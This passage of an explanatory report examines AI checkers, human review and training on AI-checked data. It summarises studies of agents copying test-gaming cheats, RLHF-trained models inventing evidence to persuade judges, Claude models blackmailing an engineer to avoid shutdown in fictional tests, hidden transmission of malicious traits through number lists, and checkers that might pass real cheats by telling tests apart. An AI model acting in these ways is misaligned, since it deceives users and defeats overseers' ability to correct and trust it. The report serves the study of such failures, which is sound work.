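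A Claude model decided whether another model and an expert had described the same error. Recchia and colleagues warn that the Claude model may favour certain ways of writing.

### Stress tests

A manager can also test whether a checker's verdict changes when it shouldn't. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes software for this built at RAND, an American research organisation. The software has a model produce altered copies of items that an AI checker is meant to grade. Some alterations should change the verdict, such as a rewrite that clearly breaks the rubric. Others should make no difference, such as extra blank lines, a paraphrase, or a longer version with the same content. The software then counts how often the checker gives the expected verdict.

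The team tested four AI checkers on four kinds of material, and none was reliable on all of them. On most of the material, the checkers did worst when only the layout had changed. They were also less stable when grading student essays from 1 to 6 than when giving yes-or-no verdicts. On paraphrased essays, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected grade only 40% of the time. However, a grade off by one point counts as a failure here, and the checkers' average error on essays was less than half a point.

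In these tests, people reviewed the test items and accepted the model's alterations unchanged for three of the four kinds of material. The fourth kind was records of AI agents carrying out tasks. GPT-4o planted rule violations in 16 records, and the reviewers had to rewrite at least one message in 14 of them, mainly because the model's safety training hampered it in writing violations. AI can therefore produce tests for AI checkers with little human work, but it may be worst at producing the violations that a manager most wants to test for.

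Three of the checkers each caught 14 of the 16 planted violations, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. With so few items, the true rates could be anywhere from about 64% to 97% for the three, and from about 44% to 86% for Claude. The tests on the other three kinds of material used only ten items each. Small tests can show that a checker has a weakness, but they're a poor basis for choosing between checkers.

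### Earlier scores and AI checkers

In many chains, the checker sees what an earlier checker decided. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tested whether this changes the verdict. Eight models graded 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 or more counting as acceptable. In one version, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the rubric. In another, it also included a note that the text was a revision, an attempt number and an earlier score. This score was a random number below 4, so it contained no information about the text.

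Seven of the eight models gave lower grades when they saw the note. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for the largest Llama model. For Claude, the share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points. The experiment didn't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the rest of the note. On one creative-writing task examined more closely, GPT-4.1 lowered its grade by about the same amount whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9.

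The researchers also tried real data from a system that sorts messages in advertising campaigns into three classes, such as compliant or prohibited. People had labelled 441 messages, and a small model had got 222 of them wrong. When GPT-4.1 relabelled those 222, it corrected 48 without seeing the small model's labels, but only 25 when it saw them.

The researchers showed GPT-4.1 an invented wrong label for each of the 219 messages that the small model had labelled correctly. Without this label, GPT-4.1 was right on 167 of them. When shown the label, it switched to the wrong answer on 17 of those 167, or 10.18%.

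All the earlier labels in these tests were wrong. In a good chain, most earlier labels are right, so a checker that tends to keep them will also keep many correct ones. But a second check is meant to catch the wrong labels, and the earlier label did harm in those cases.

Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore earlier verdicts had mixed results. On the advertising messages, this warning removed the average loss of accuracy, though GPT-4.1 still switched to the invented label on 7 of 163 messages. The warning did not reduce the drop in grades when GPT-4.1 graded a summary, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made the drop larger. The surest remedy is to hide the earlier verdict from the checker. In the tutoring study, the checking models always saw the first label, so they may have kept some errors that a model labelling from scratch would have avoided.

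AI checkers may also favour their own work. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested recent models on tasks from its staff's work and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. A model in a chain may therefore discard the better answer when it has to choose between its own and a person's. This is consistent with the good results of self-checks on the tutoring messages, because there the model compared a label with a written rubric, not its own work with someone else's.

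### What drafting models do after a verdict

Verdicts can also change what the drafting models produce. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, has the impression that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even if the user wanted something else. Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents to measure how reward hacking spreads among agents that see each other's work (*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*).

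Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a set of visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions told agents not to write code for specific test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by adding a line that returned the wrong value for just that input.

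Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and 7% of its agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier programs. The system marked each program as accepted if it passed the visible tests and as rejected if it didn't. Of the agents that saw a cheating program marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

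Both the cheat's label and the cheat itself seemed to influence whether agents copied it. In one experiment, Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, which reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Most agents also copied a cheat that the file marked as rejected. Agents may have treated acceptance as permission, since they often mentioned it in their written reasoning. They may also have copied the cheat because it showed them a method that worked. Every honest program in the file had failed a test, and only the cheat had passed.

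Vaid then replaced the automatic label with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 also cheated.

It is hard to judge how much of that 34% came from seeing the cheat, because small changes in the instructions had large effects. When the file was empty, 4 of 68 agents working in teams (6%) cheated. In another group, agents worked alone and also read one sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, and 30 of 68 (44%) cheated. That sentence alone produced a higher rate of cheating than the reviewed cheats did.

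In a data chain, a change in the drafts can matter more than the checker's verdict on any single item. Suppose a checker catches 80% of cheats and never rejects honest work. If 7% of the drafts are cheats, about 1.5% of the accepted items will be. If 34% of the drafts are cheats because the drafting models have seen earlier cheats, the share rises to about 9.3%. The checker's catch rate is still 80%, so a manager would have to track how many drafts it rejects to notice the change.

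Warnings helped mainly before the system had accepted a cheat. An honest agent posted a message in the team's chat that named the faulty test and the rule. After this warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the shared file marked it as accepted. Vaid suggests that a system should mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the shared file might also help, but the experiments did not include this.

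The influence of an accepted cheat faded once the context changed. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. The models' weights stayed fixed, so the experiments didn't test what happens if an accepted cheat enters a training set.

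Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so it is uncertain how far the results carry over to labels or essays. Vaid's count of cheats also depends on AI. A program flagged suspicious code, and language models that did not know the experimental condition read the flagged programs and a random tenth of the others.

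### Checking items or managing checkers

The practical reason to move people away from checking single items is that it can save time. In the earlier example, the AI checker left 400 errors in a batch of 8,000 items, and the reviewer can recognise only 80 of them. At two minutes per item, she needs about 267 hours to read everything. Suppose all 80 errors have the same cause, such as a criterion that lets early rounding pass. A random sample of 300 items takes her ten hours and should contain about three of the 80. If she understands the cause from those three, she can rewrite the criterion, run the checker again and remove all 80.

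If the 80 errors have 80 different causes, she finds only three of them through the sample and has to read everything to find the rest. Neither method removes the other 320 errors, which she can't recognise. Managing is therefore most attractive when the checker's mistakes are systematic. The stress tests and the work on earlier scores suggest that many of them are, since the same change in layout or context repeatedly pushed the same checker in the same direction.

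Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who ran the routing experiment, give three reasons for keeping people involved even if AI raters become better overall: complementary skills, human values and trust. They expect that people may train and evaluate AI raters, or write the rules that AI applies, instead of checking items themselves.

One argument for combining people with AI is that AI skills are uneven, so AI may fail on particular problems even in a field where it is better than people on average. The combination may also be harder to fool, because a system that learns to exploit the weaknesses of one may not fool the other. The routing results support the first point, since people beat the AI on the sentences where it had low confidence. But in *FindTheFlaws*, models that are now more than a year old identified errors about as well as experts or better in most fields, so the share of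 items on which people help is probably shrinking.

The second point looks stronger. An extra blank line is unlikely to change the grade a person gives an essay, but it did change some AI checkers' verdicts. A manager can use this advantage without reading every item by comparing the checker's verdicts on the original and altered versions, though she still has to think of testing blank lines.

The argument from values starts from the idea that people are the source of information about what people want. Their preferences also change, and Jain and colleagues doubt that AI can work out what people want in entirely new situations without asking them. Critics agree that this information comes from people but don't think people therefore need to review each decision. People contradict one another and themselves, and their conclusions shift with how a question is framed or what they have recently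 read. The critics want AI to learn an account of human values that holds up despite these inconsistencies.

A more radical objection is that a capable AI could predict what a committee of people would say about a proposal. If its predictions are accurate, holding the meeting adds nothing, and it may even do harm because real people can be manipulated.

That argument depends on the predictions being accurate. Testing their accuracy requires asking real people, comparing their answers with the predictions, and doing so again as people's views change. The comparison may need far fewer people than checking every item, so the argument weakens the case for item checks but does not remove the need for human judgement.

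The experiments on judgement labels complicate both positions. In one study, a person reviewed tutoring messages that a researcher and Gemini had labelled differently. Without knowing which label came from which source, she chose Gemini's slightly more often. A human label is therefore not necessarily a better guide to what people mean by "prompting" or "scaffolding". But the study still needed a person to settle the disagreements, and a different person might have chosen differently. The two experts who labelled messages to AI companions also often disagreed with each other. Even when an AI accurately predicts a committee's judgements, its predictions depend on who was chosen for the committee.

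Jain and colleagues worry that more capable AI systems might deliberately sabotage the rating process. People can do so too, they write, but societies have long experience in deciding whom to trust and in guarding against those who abuse that trust. Critics of human control can answer that people are easy to mislead, and the experiments on reviewers who follow an AI's wrong verdict support this point.

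Vaid's results offer some evidence on whether AI systems can check other AI systems. The workers and the AI reviewer were the same model, gpt-5.6-luna. The model often broke a rule in its instructions when it was a worker, but caught almost every violation of that rule when it was the reviewer. Using the same model for both roles did not make the reviewer lenient, at least where the cheating was obvious in the code.

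The reviewer in that experiment had no reason to let a cheat pass, but Jain and colleagues are concerned about a checker that does. If such a checker can tell a test from real work, it might reject every planted cheat and approve the real ones. A manager could then learn little about it from its score on known-answer items, just as Ann could learn little about Bob if he could see which nights she had taken money from the till.

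## Experiments that train a model on the checked data

The CriticGPT researchers lacked the resources to test whether checking the data better produces a better model. Other researchers have trained models on data from different sources and compared the results.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

In a constructed example, a company collects 1,000 comparisons between a right and a wrong solution to problems like the one about the coat. Tired reviewers pick the wrong solution 20% of the time, at random. A reward model trained on their choices learns to predict that reviewers will pick the right solution 80% of the time, so it scores that solution about 1.4 points higher. A model trained to get high scores from the reward model will therefore learn the right method despite the wrong labels.

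Random errors still make each label less informative. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong, learning the same thing takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, which is about 2.8 times as many when 20% are wrong and 25 times as many when 40% are wrong.

Consistent errors don't average out, as in the earlier example of the wrong medicine doses. If reviewers always prefer the solution with the faulty 4% step, the model will learn that step even if 99% of all labels are correct.

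Training against a reward model can also make a rare mistake common. Suppose 5% of a model's draft answers contain an invented quotation, and the reward model gives these answers its highest scores. If the model drafts 16 answers to each question and training reinforces the best-scoring one, that answer will contain an invented quotation 56% of the time.

### AI ratings against human ratings

The best-known early comparison of human and AI ratings is Google's *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained one small language model with reward models that had learned from either existing human ratings or a larger model's ratings. The larger model rated each pair of answers twice, once in each order, because the order could influence its choice. People then judged the results without using either reward model.

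| Task and measure | Trained on human ratings | Trained on AI ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to those of the starting model | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answers preferred to those of the starting model | 64% | 63% |
| Answers judged harmless | 76% | 88% |

The starting model had learned only by imitating example answers, and 64% of its answers counted as harmless. People who compared the two trained models directly preferred each about equally often on the first two tasks. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI ratings cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. They also found that training on both kinds of rating together gave no improvement over training on human ratings alone.

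The study used models from 2023 and tasks that most readers can judge, such as whether a summary covers a Reddit post. The human evaluators made much the same kind of judgement as the original raters, so the evaluation would not have revealed a kind of error that both groups overlooked.

### Overruling the human labels

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft tested whether combining AI labels with human labels on a few carefully chosen examples could work better than using either alone. They used two public datasets of paired answers, one of conversations with an assistant and one of summaries of Reddit posts. They first had GPT-4o choose the better answer in every pair, then trained a reward model on its choices.

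The team then used the reward model to help find GPT-4o's mistakes. For each pair, they subtracted the score of the answer GPT-4o had rejected from the score of the one it had chosen. A large positive difference means that the choice fits the pattern in the rest of the data. The method automatically reverses the choices with the most negative differences and sends the next most negative ones to people to label. For the next round of training, it includes each human label four times and removes many of the doubtful AI labels.

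With human labels for 6% of the conversations and 7% of the summaries, the reward model's agreement with the standard was 89.6% on the conversations and 88.0% on the summaries, compared with GPT-4o's 74.7% and 78.8%. In a smaller test on the conversations, accuracy stayed near 75% when the method used no human labels. It also stayed there when the team added human labels without repeating them or removing doubtful labels, apparently because the far more numerous AI labels outweighed the human ones.

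The team collected no new human labels for this experiment. When the method asked for a human label, they looked it up in the existing dataset, where they had already changed many of the labels. They had trained a reward model on all the original human choices and reversed every choice the model disagreed with, which was 25% of those on conversations and 20% of those on summaries. Measured against the revised labels, the people who originally labelled the conversations were about as accurate as GPT-4o.

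Xu and colleagues trained one model on the original labels and another on the revised ones to see whether the reversals helped. The table shows how often each model's answers beat those of a model trained only by imitation.

| Labels used in training | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's labels | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o's labels, with a few random human ones | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
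| Human labels after the reversals | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| Xu and colleagues' method | 58.1% | 62.3% |

The test used 4,000 prompts for each dataset, so chance could move each figure by about 1.5 points either way. The reversals clearly helped on conversations, but their effect on summaries was too small to distinguish from chance.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged which answer was better in all these comparisons. The team chose a model from a different company than GPT-4o's to avoid favouritism, and asked it for the ranking most people would give. They did not ask people, so the evidence that a model was right to overrule the human raters comes from another model.

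Reversing labels that don't fit the overall pattern should remove scattered mistakes. But if most raters made the same mistake, the reward model would learn it and reverse the labels of the few who were right. On questions of taste, this method would remove the minority's view.

### Training on rubrics written by AI

Three studies from 2026 trained models on rubrics that AI had written, with different amounts of human involvement. Experts contributed most directly to *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026), in which a team at the investment company Vanguard trained a small model to rewrite questions so that a search system finds better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the team turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria. Before training,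 the team checked that an AI checker using the rubric ranked the rewrites as the experts did. This was an easy test because it used the same rewrites that had produced the rubric.

The training method, GRPO, has the model make several attempts at each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing from them. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail all eight attempts in a group 43% of the time, and even a perfectly accurate right-or-wrong reward then gives them all the same score. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the attempts received different scores in only 6.5% of groups under a right-or-wrong reward, compared with 44% under their own reward.

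The reward combined the rubric score with an automatic measure of whether the search had found a passage containing the known answer. It improved scores by up to 6% on a search measure that counts the top three results. The finer scale may have contributed as much to this improvement as the experts' judgement. The training questions also came from a public collection, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method captures financial expertise.

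Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) produced the rubrics in *Rubricon* without human ratings. Language models drafted and revised the criteria, partly by testing which ones a strong model's answers met more often than a weak model's. Physicians still contributed, because the model that wrote the medical rubrics saw their example answers. The team then trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,204 prompts from HealthBench, the medical test with physicians' criteria, and tested it on 500 others.

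An AI checker scored the test answers against the physicians' own rubrics. The Rubricon model scored 0.739, 20.5% higher than before training and 4.5% higher than a model trained on rubrics from the best competing method. The same checker had supplied the rewards during training, so the model might have learned to write answers that this checker in particular scores highly. When two other checkers regraded the answers, the Rubricon model stayed ahead, but its score fell to 0.675 with one and 0.571 with the other.

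The paper doesn't show how much better a model would do if trained on the physicians' rubrics. The team did train on these at first, to find settings that worked, but published no score for the result. They instead measured how similarly the two kinds of rubric ranked eight answers to the same question. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the average for the medical questions was 0.388. This was the best result among the methods they compared, but it leaves a lot of disagreement with the experts. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and improve such rubrics.

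Gunjal and colleagues' medical comparison remains the more direct evidence on this gap. It found that a model trained with model-written rubrics did about as well as one trained with human-written rubrics. The two findings can both be true, because a rubric that often puts two similar answers in the wrong order can still improve a model if its mistakes are scattered.

In *ARES*, Li, Bao and colleagues (2026) produced training data without people. A Gemini model turned web pages and other documents into questions, each with a reference answer and a rubric, and a Claude model checked the questions and rubrics. The team kept about 72% of the items, or 101,847. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on these items and used another model to apply the rubrics.

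The most informative part of the study kept the questions the same and changed only the reward. The table shows the results on HealthBench, the results on IFEval, and the average over seven tests. IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions about things like format and length.

| What the AI checker used to grade answers | HealthBench | IFEval | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
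| No rubric or reference answer | 44.4 | 34.2 | 49.5 |
| One general rubric for all questions | 46.0 | 45.7 | 51.8 |
| The reference answer | 50.1 | 10.5 | 46.3 |
| The rubric written for each question | 41.5 | 54.9 | 52.7 |

The rubrics that AI wrote for individual questions gave the best average but the worst result in medicine. Their lead depends on one test, IFEval, without which the general rubric would lead by 52.8 to 52.3. A developer who had checked only whether the questions were sound could not have predicted any of these differences. Li and colleagues advise combining automated rubrics with human oversight, but did not test what that would add.

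### Training for human approval

Human raters can also lead a model astray. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured, before and after training, whether people approved of a model's answers and whether the answers were correct. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program.

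The story judges were 35 people hired online, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. They could look at the story but had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students of computing or electronics judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases. People without a time limit had already determined the correct answers about the stories, and programs were checked for correctness with an average of 34 tests each.

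| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model trained on similar story questions | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

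After training, the model's answers were hardly more likely to be correct, but they were more convincing. The model made up evidence and attributed it to the story, or cited only the passages that supported its choice. Its programs more often passed the few tests that the judges wrote, even when they failed on harder cases. The programming reward encouraged this, because the researchers had modelled it on judges who typically wrote two or three simple tests.

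*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR blog post by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, describes a later attempt to reproduce the result that changed how it can be interpreted. They found that the original code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, or word pieces, when the average story had about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given the question, the answers and the argument, but no part of the story.

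The model therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't identify it, so training could only teach the model to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original setup, the trained model chose the same option about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then switched to a newer model that could read the whole story, gave the story to the reward model too, and had the model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they used the new model but still cut the story short, accuracy stayed near guessing. Of the three setups, they tested only the one with the general reward model, and they did not repeat the experiment with human judges. In the programming task, they found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but did not retrain that model.

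The original researchers replied that the limits were intentional, because real reviewers with little time can't read long documents either. Their paper had presented the training as standard practice and did not mention the cuts, so it is weak evidence about RLHF in general. It does support the narrower conclusion that training can reward whatever sounds plausible when the grader can't see the facts, and that hurried reviewers may accept it even with the facts in front of them.

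Some chains may work under similar conditions, such as a reviewer grading a summary without opening the document. Rubricon's AI checker is given only an answer and one criterion, not the question, so the criterion must contain all the facts the checker needs.

### Correct examples that taught little

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic in May, tested ways to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first had Claude write scenarios similar to the test and used an AI checker to keep only transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. Training on about 10,000 of these transcripts lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, although every example showed the right action.

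The team also tried selecting transcripts with the reward model they used for RLHF, which worked even less well. They believe that the reward model, like Claude, had a poor sense of what good behaviour looks like in such situations. If so, it could not select the transcripts that would have corrected Claude.

The quality of the reasoning mattered more. When the team gave Claude extra instructions for writing the answers, such as being open about its uncertainty and respecting established rules, Claude explained its values more often. Training on those answers, with the instructions removed, reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and training on roughly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

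An even smaller dataset, of about 3 million tokens, had the same effect as 85 million tokens of the scenarios that resembled the test. In its conversations, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks the assistant for advice, so the assistant doesn't have to act itself. In one example, a security expert wants to let software shut down parts of a power grid with less human approval. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of its behaviour.

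Claude both wrote and checked this dataset. It divided the company's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave, into parts. It then invented situations, drafted and improved the users' messages, and wrote the answers. A fresh instance of Claude rewrote each answer to match the relevant part of the constitution. Without this rewriting, misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. The check therefore helped by improving the answers, and a filter that only accepted or rejected them would have missed most of the benefit.

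People wrote the constitution and the instructions, and someone read enough drafts to complain that the invented users wrote long, tidy messages and introduced themselves by name. But Kutasov and colleagues list no step for this dataset in which a person approves individual items.

The evidence for the checked data's quality comes from how the trained model behaves on tests that look very different from that data. Training on scenarios like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate automated audits. A developer who relies on a test as the last check therefore has to keep similar material out of the training data, or the score stops being informative. Kutasov and colleagues add that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations nobody has tried.

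Other material also helped, including invented documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. A large collection of both reduced the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%. This material also came from language models.

### Damage that no single item shows

The filters in these experiments judge one item at a time, so they can miss problems in the collection as a whole, such as the gradual disappearance of unusual items. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described an extreme case in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a language model on Wikipedia text, had it write the training text for the next model, and repeated the process. Later models wrote worse and worse text, a decline the researchers called model collapse. After nine rounds, a model answered a prompt about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits.

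Chance alone can start the process. Suppose 10 of 1,000 training texts are in a rare dialect. Each new model writes 1,000 texts, and on average the dialect is as common in them as in the texts the model learned from. The number of dialect texts rises or falls by chance in each round, and once it reaches zero the dialect can't come back. After 20 rounds, there is about a 40% chance that the dialect has disappeared.

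A checker can speed up the loss of a dialect from the training data. If it wrongly rejects 30% of good texts in the dialect but only 5% of other good texts, the dialect's share shrinks by about a quarter each round. A dialect that starts at 1% of the texts falls to about 0.05% after ten rounds, even though every text that passed the check was good.

Critics replied that developers don't throw away their real data in each round. Quentin Bertrand and colleagues showed that repeated training can remain stable if the first model is good enough and the share of real data is large enough. In experiments reported in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that training each model on the original data plus everything earlier models wrote kept the errors from growing without limit.

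A simple case shows why. Suppose each model only has to learn an average, such as the typical length of an answer, from *n* new examples per round. Let σ² be the variance of the lengths. If each model learns only from its predecessor's examples, every round adds a new random error of the same size, and the expected squared error after *k* rounds is

k × σ²/n

If each model learns from all the examples so far, including the real ones, the newest batch is only one part in *k* of the total, so the error it adds shrinks with every round. The expected squared error is then

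(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²) × σ²/n

After 20 rounds, the first error is 20 times the original and the second is about 1.6 times the original. The second never exceeds 1.65 times the original, even though real data makes up a shrinking share of the total.

This solution prevents random drift from accumulating, but it doesn't correct a bias that the drafting models or checkers add in every round. It also requires developers to know which data is real. Labels that people chose after seeing an AI suggestion may not count as real, since such suggestions considerably changed the mix of labels in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment.

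In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a preference through seemingly unrelated data. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A program removed everything that wasn't a list in the required format. Another copy of the same model, trained on the remaining lists, named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

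Harmful tendencies spread in the same way. The researchers generated numbers with a model that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code, and removed those with bad associations, such as 666. Models trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions about 10% of the time, compared with under 1% for models trained on numbers from a normal model. A human reviewer would have seen only numbers, and AI checkers that looked for the trait in the data couldn't reliably find it.

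The effect mostly disappeared when the model that wrote the data (the teacher) and the model that learned from it (the student) had different base models. A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose a model's output for an input *x* is the product θ·x, where θ stands for its internal settings. The teacher started from the same θ as the student, but its training added a change δ. If the student learns to imitate the teacher's output for any input at all, its settings move by η(δ·x)x, where η is a small positive number. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

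δ·η(δ·x)x = η(δ·x)²

which is never negative. Whatever the input is about, imitation moves the student toward the teacher's change or leaves it where it was, but never moves it away. If the student starts from different settings, the gap between the two models also contains the difference between their starting points, so the movement can go in any direction. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version for neural networks, for a single small step of training.

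This condition can easily occur in practice, because companies often use their own models to write training data. Kutasov and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to write the dataset of ethical advice, and they also trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4. They chose it over the larger Claude Opus 4 because Opus was more prone to the misbehaviour they wanted to remove. Hidden transmission probably doesn't explain much of their result, since data written by the same model had little effect without the final rewriting.

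A developer who suspects that a drafting model has a bad trait can test that model before using its data, or have a model with a different base write the items. Reading the drafting model's output more carefully will not solve the problem.

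## Company documents on working pipelines

Training experiments show how data can change a model, but learning how companies produce the data for the models they sell mostly means reading what they publish. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, often describe their methods in technical reports. Developers of closed models publish system cards, which cover a new model's abilities, tests and risks. European law now also requires a public summary of the training data. Journalists have obtained some internal documents as well.

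Closed developers write little about the people in their pipelines. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, lists public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models as its sources. Workers hired through data platforms choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. The paragraph about them doesn't include the number of workers, the number of items or an error rate.

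Open-weight developers give more detail, but not always much more. Shan and Shao found rubric-like criteria in reports on four Chinese model families (Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4). GLM-5's developers, for example, judge chat and role-playing data on qualities such as creativity, coherence and consistency over long conversations. Shan and Shao add that companies often only partly document these practices.

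### Tasks that come with a grader

The 2026 reports describe in most detail the tasks for AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out work. An agent attempts a task in an environment, a simulated workplace that usually has an automatic grader to score the result.

Suppose an AI agent's task is to enter three invoices totaling 1,240 euros in a shop's accounting software. A program looks up the total in the database and awards a point if it is 1,240. The agent tries many times, and training reinforces the attempts that earned the point. If the agent can overwrite the total without entering any invoices, it also earns the point. If the program requires the invoices in an order that the instructions don't mention, it rejects correct work done in another order.

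People supervising these pipelines often check the grader instead of the answers, because repairing the grader corrects the scores of all later attempts rather than just one. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super made 16 attempts per task during reinforcement learning, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Its training included 2,847 programming problems from past competitions, each with a program for testing solutions that someone had validated beforehand.

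Companies also sell ready-made environments. Scale AI's *Frontier Training Data. Ready Today* is a catalogue of datasets and environments that customers can license and receive within weeks. It includes simulated companies, code repositories with programs that test an agent's changes, and tasks with rubrics for both the outcome and the steps. Scale AI advertises that experts build the data around tasks that the best models still fail. The catalogue is a sales page and has no figures on how often the graders are wrong.

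The startup Bespoke Labs builds simulated firms with codebases, support tickets, email and Slack threads. Dina (2026) reports in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* that the company has raised $40 million, partly from people who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

Training on such tasks can improve a model. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) compares the model before and after training on expert-built tasks. On AutomationBench, a test of professional work, its pass rate rose from 10% to 33% on human-resources tasks and from 20% to 25% on customer-support tasks, though the second increase could be chance. But a collection of tasks can raise the average score and still contain faulty graders, so a buyer has to test the graders separately.

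The developers of a model called Beam bought tasks from vendors, covering fields such as manufacturing, insurance and law, and added others from an open collection. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), they required that nobody could guess the expected answer from the instructions alone, and that an agent would fail if it left the environment unchanged. They also removed tasks graded on requirements that the instructions never stated. In the invoice example, these checks would catch both the hidden rule about the order and a database that already showed 1,240 euros at the start.

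Successful attempts can also become examples for a model to imitate. The Beam developers kept an attempt from their own tasks only if it earned the full reward, fit within 64,000 tokens, and passed a further grader that judged whether it was worth imitating. That grader could detect an agent overwriting the total, because it examines the attempt, not just the final state of the database. They kept at most three attempts per task, which prevents easy tasks from filling the dataset.

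### From 60,000 tasks to 2,000

*Let It Flow* (2025), the report on an agent model named ROME, gives figures for a whole selection process, which started with about 60,000 candidate tasks. Some were a random sample of synthesized tasks, and people annotated each one to ensure it was correct. Others were expert tasks modelled on long, difficult software engineering jobs.

Several strong open models and an early version of the team's own model then attempted the tasks. The team estimated each task's difficulty from the share of attempts that passed, and kept about 2,000 moderately difficult tasks. It also removed tasks that depended on unreliable outside services and tasks whose descriptions did not match their tests. People had already annotated the synthesized tasks for correctness, but the team still checked for these mismatches.

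About one candidate in thirty survived, but most of the others were removed based on difficulty, so this isn't an error rate. The total doesn't show how many tasks the annotators found to be wrong, which would be a better indicator of the quality of the drafts and of how much the human check contributed.

Selecting by difficulty also removes some faulty graders. A grader may be rejecting everything if no model ever passes the task, or accepting anything if every model does. But selecting by difficulty can miss faults that produce a moderate pass rate. If an agent passes the invoice task in 8 of 20 attempts, but overwrote the total in 4 of those 8, the 40% pass rate still looks ideal.

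*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a similar filter with an AI checker in the first step. The pool contained 14,399 environments in which an agent works by typing commands. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged each of them against rubrics, and a capable agent then tried to solve those that passed. About 3,500, or one in four, passed both steps. If an environment passed the rubrics but the agent couldn't solve it, the researchers counted it as too hard, though some of these may instead have faults that GPT-5.4 missed.

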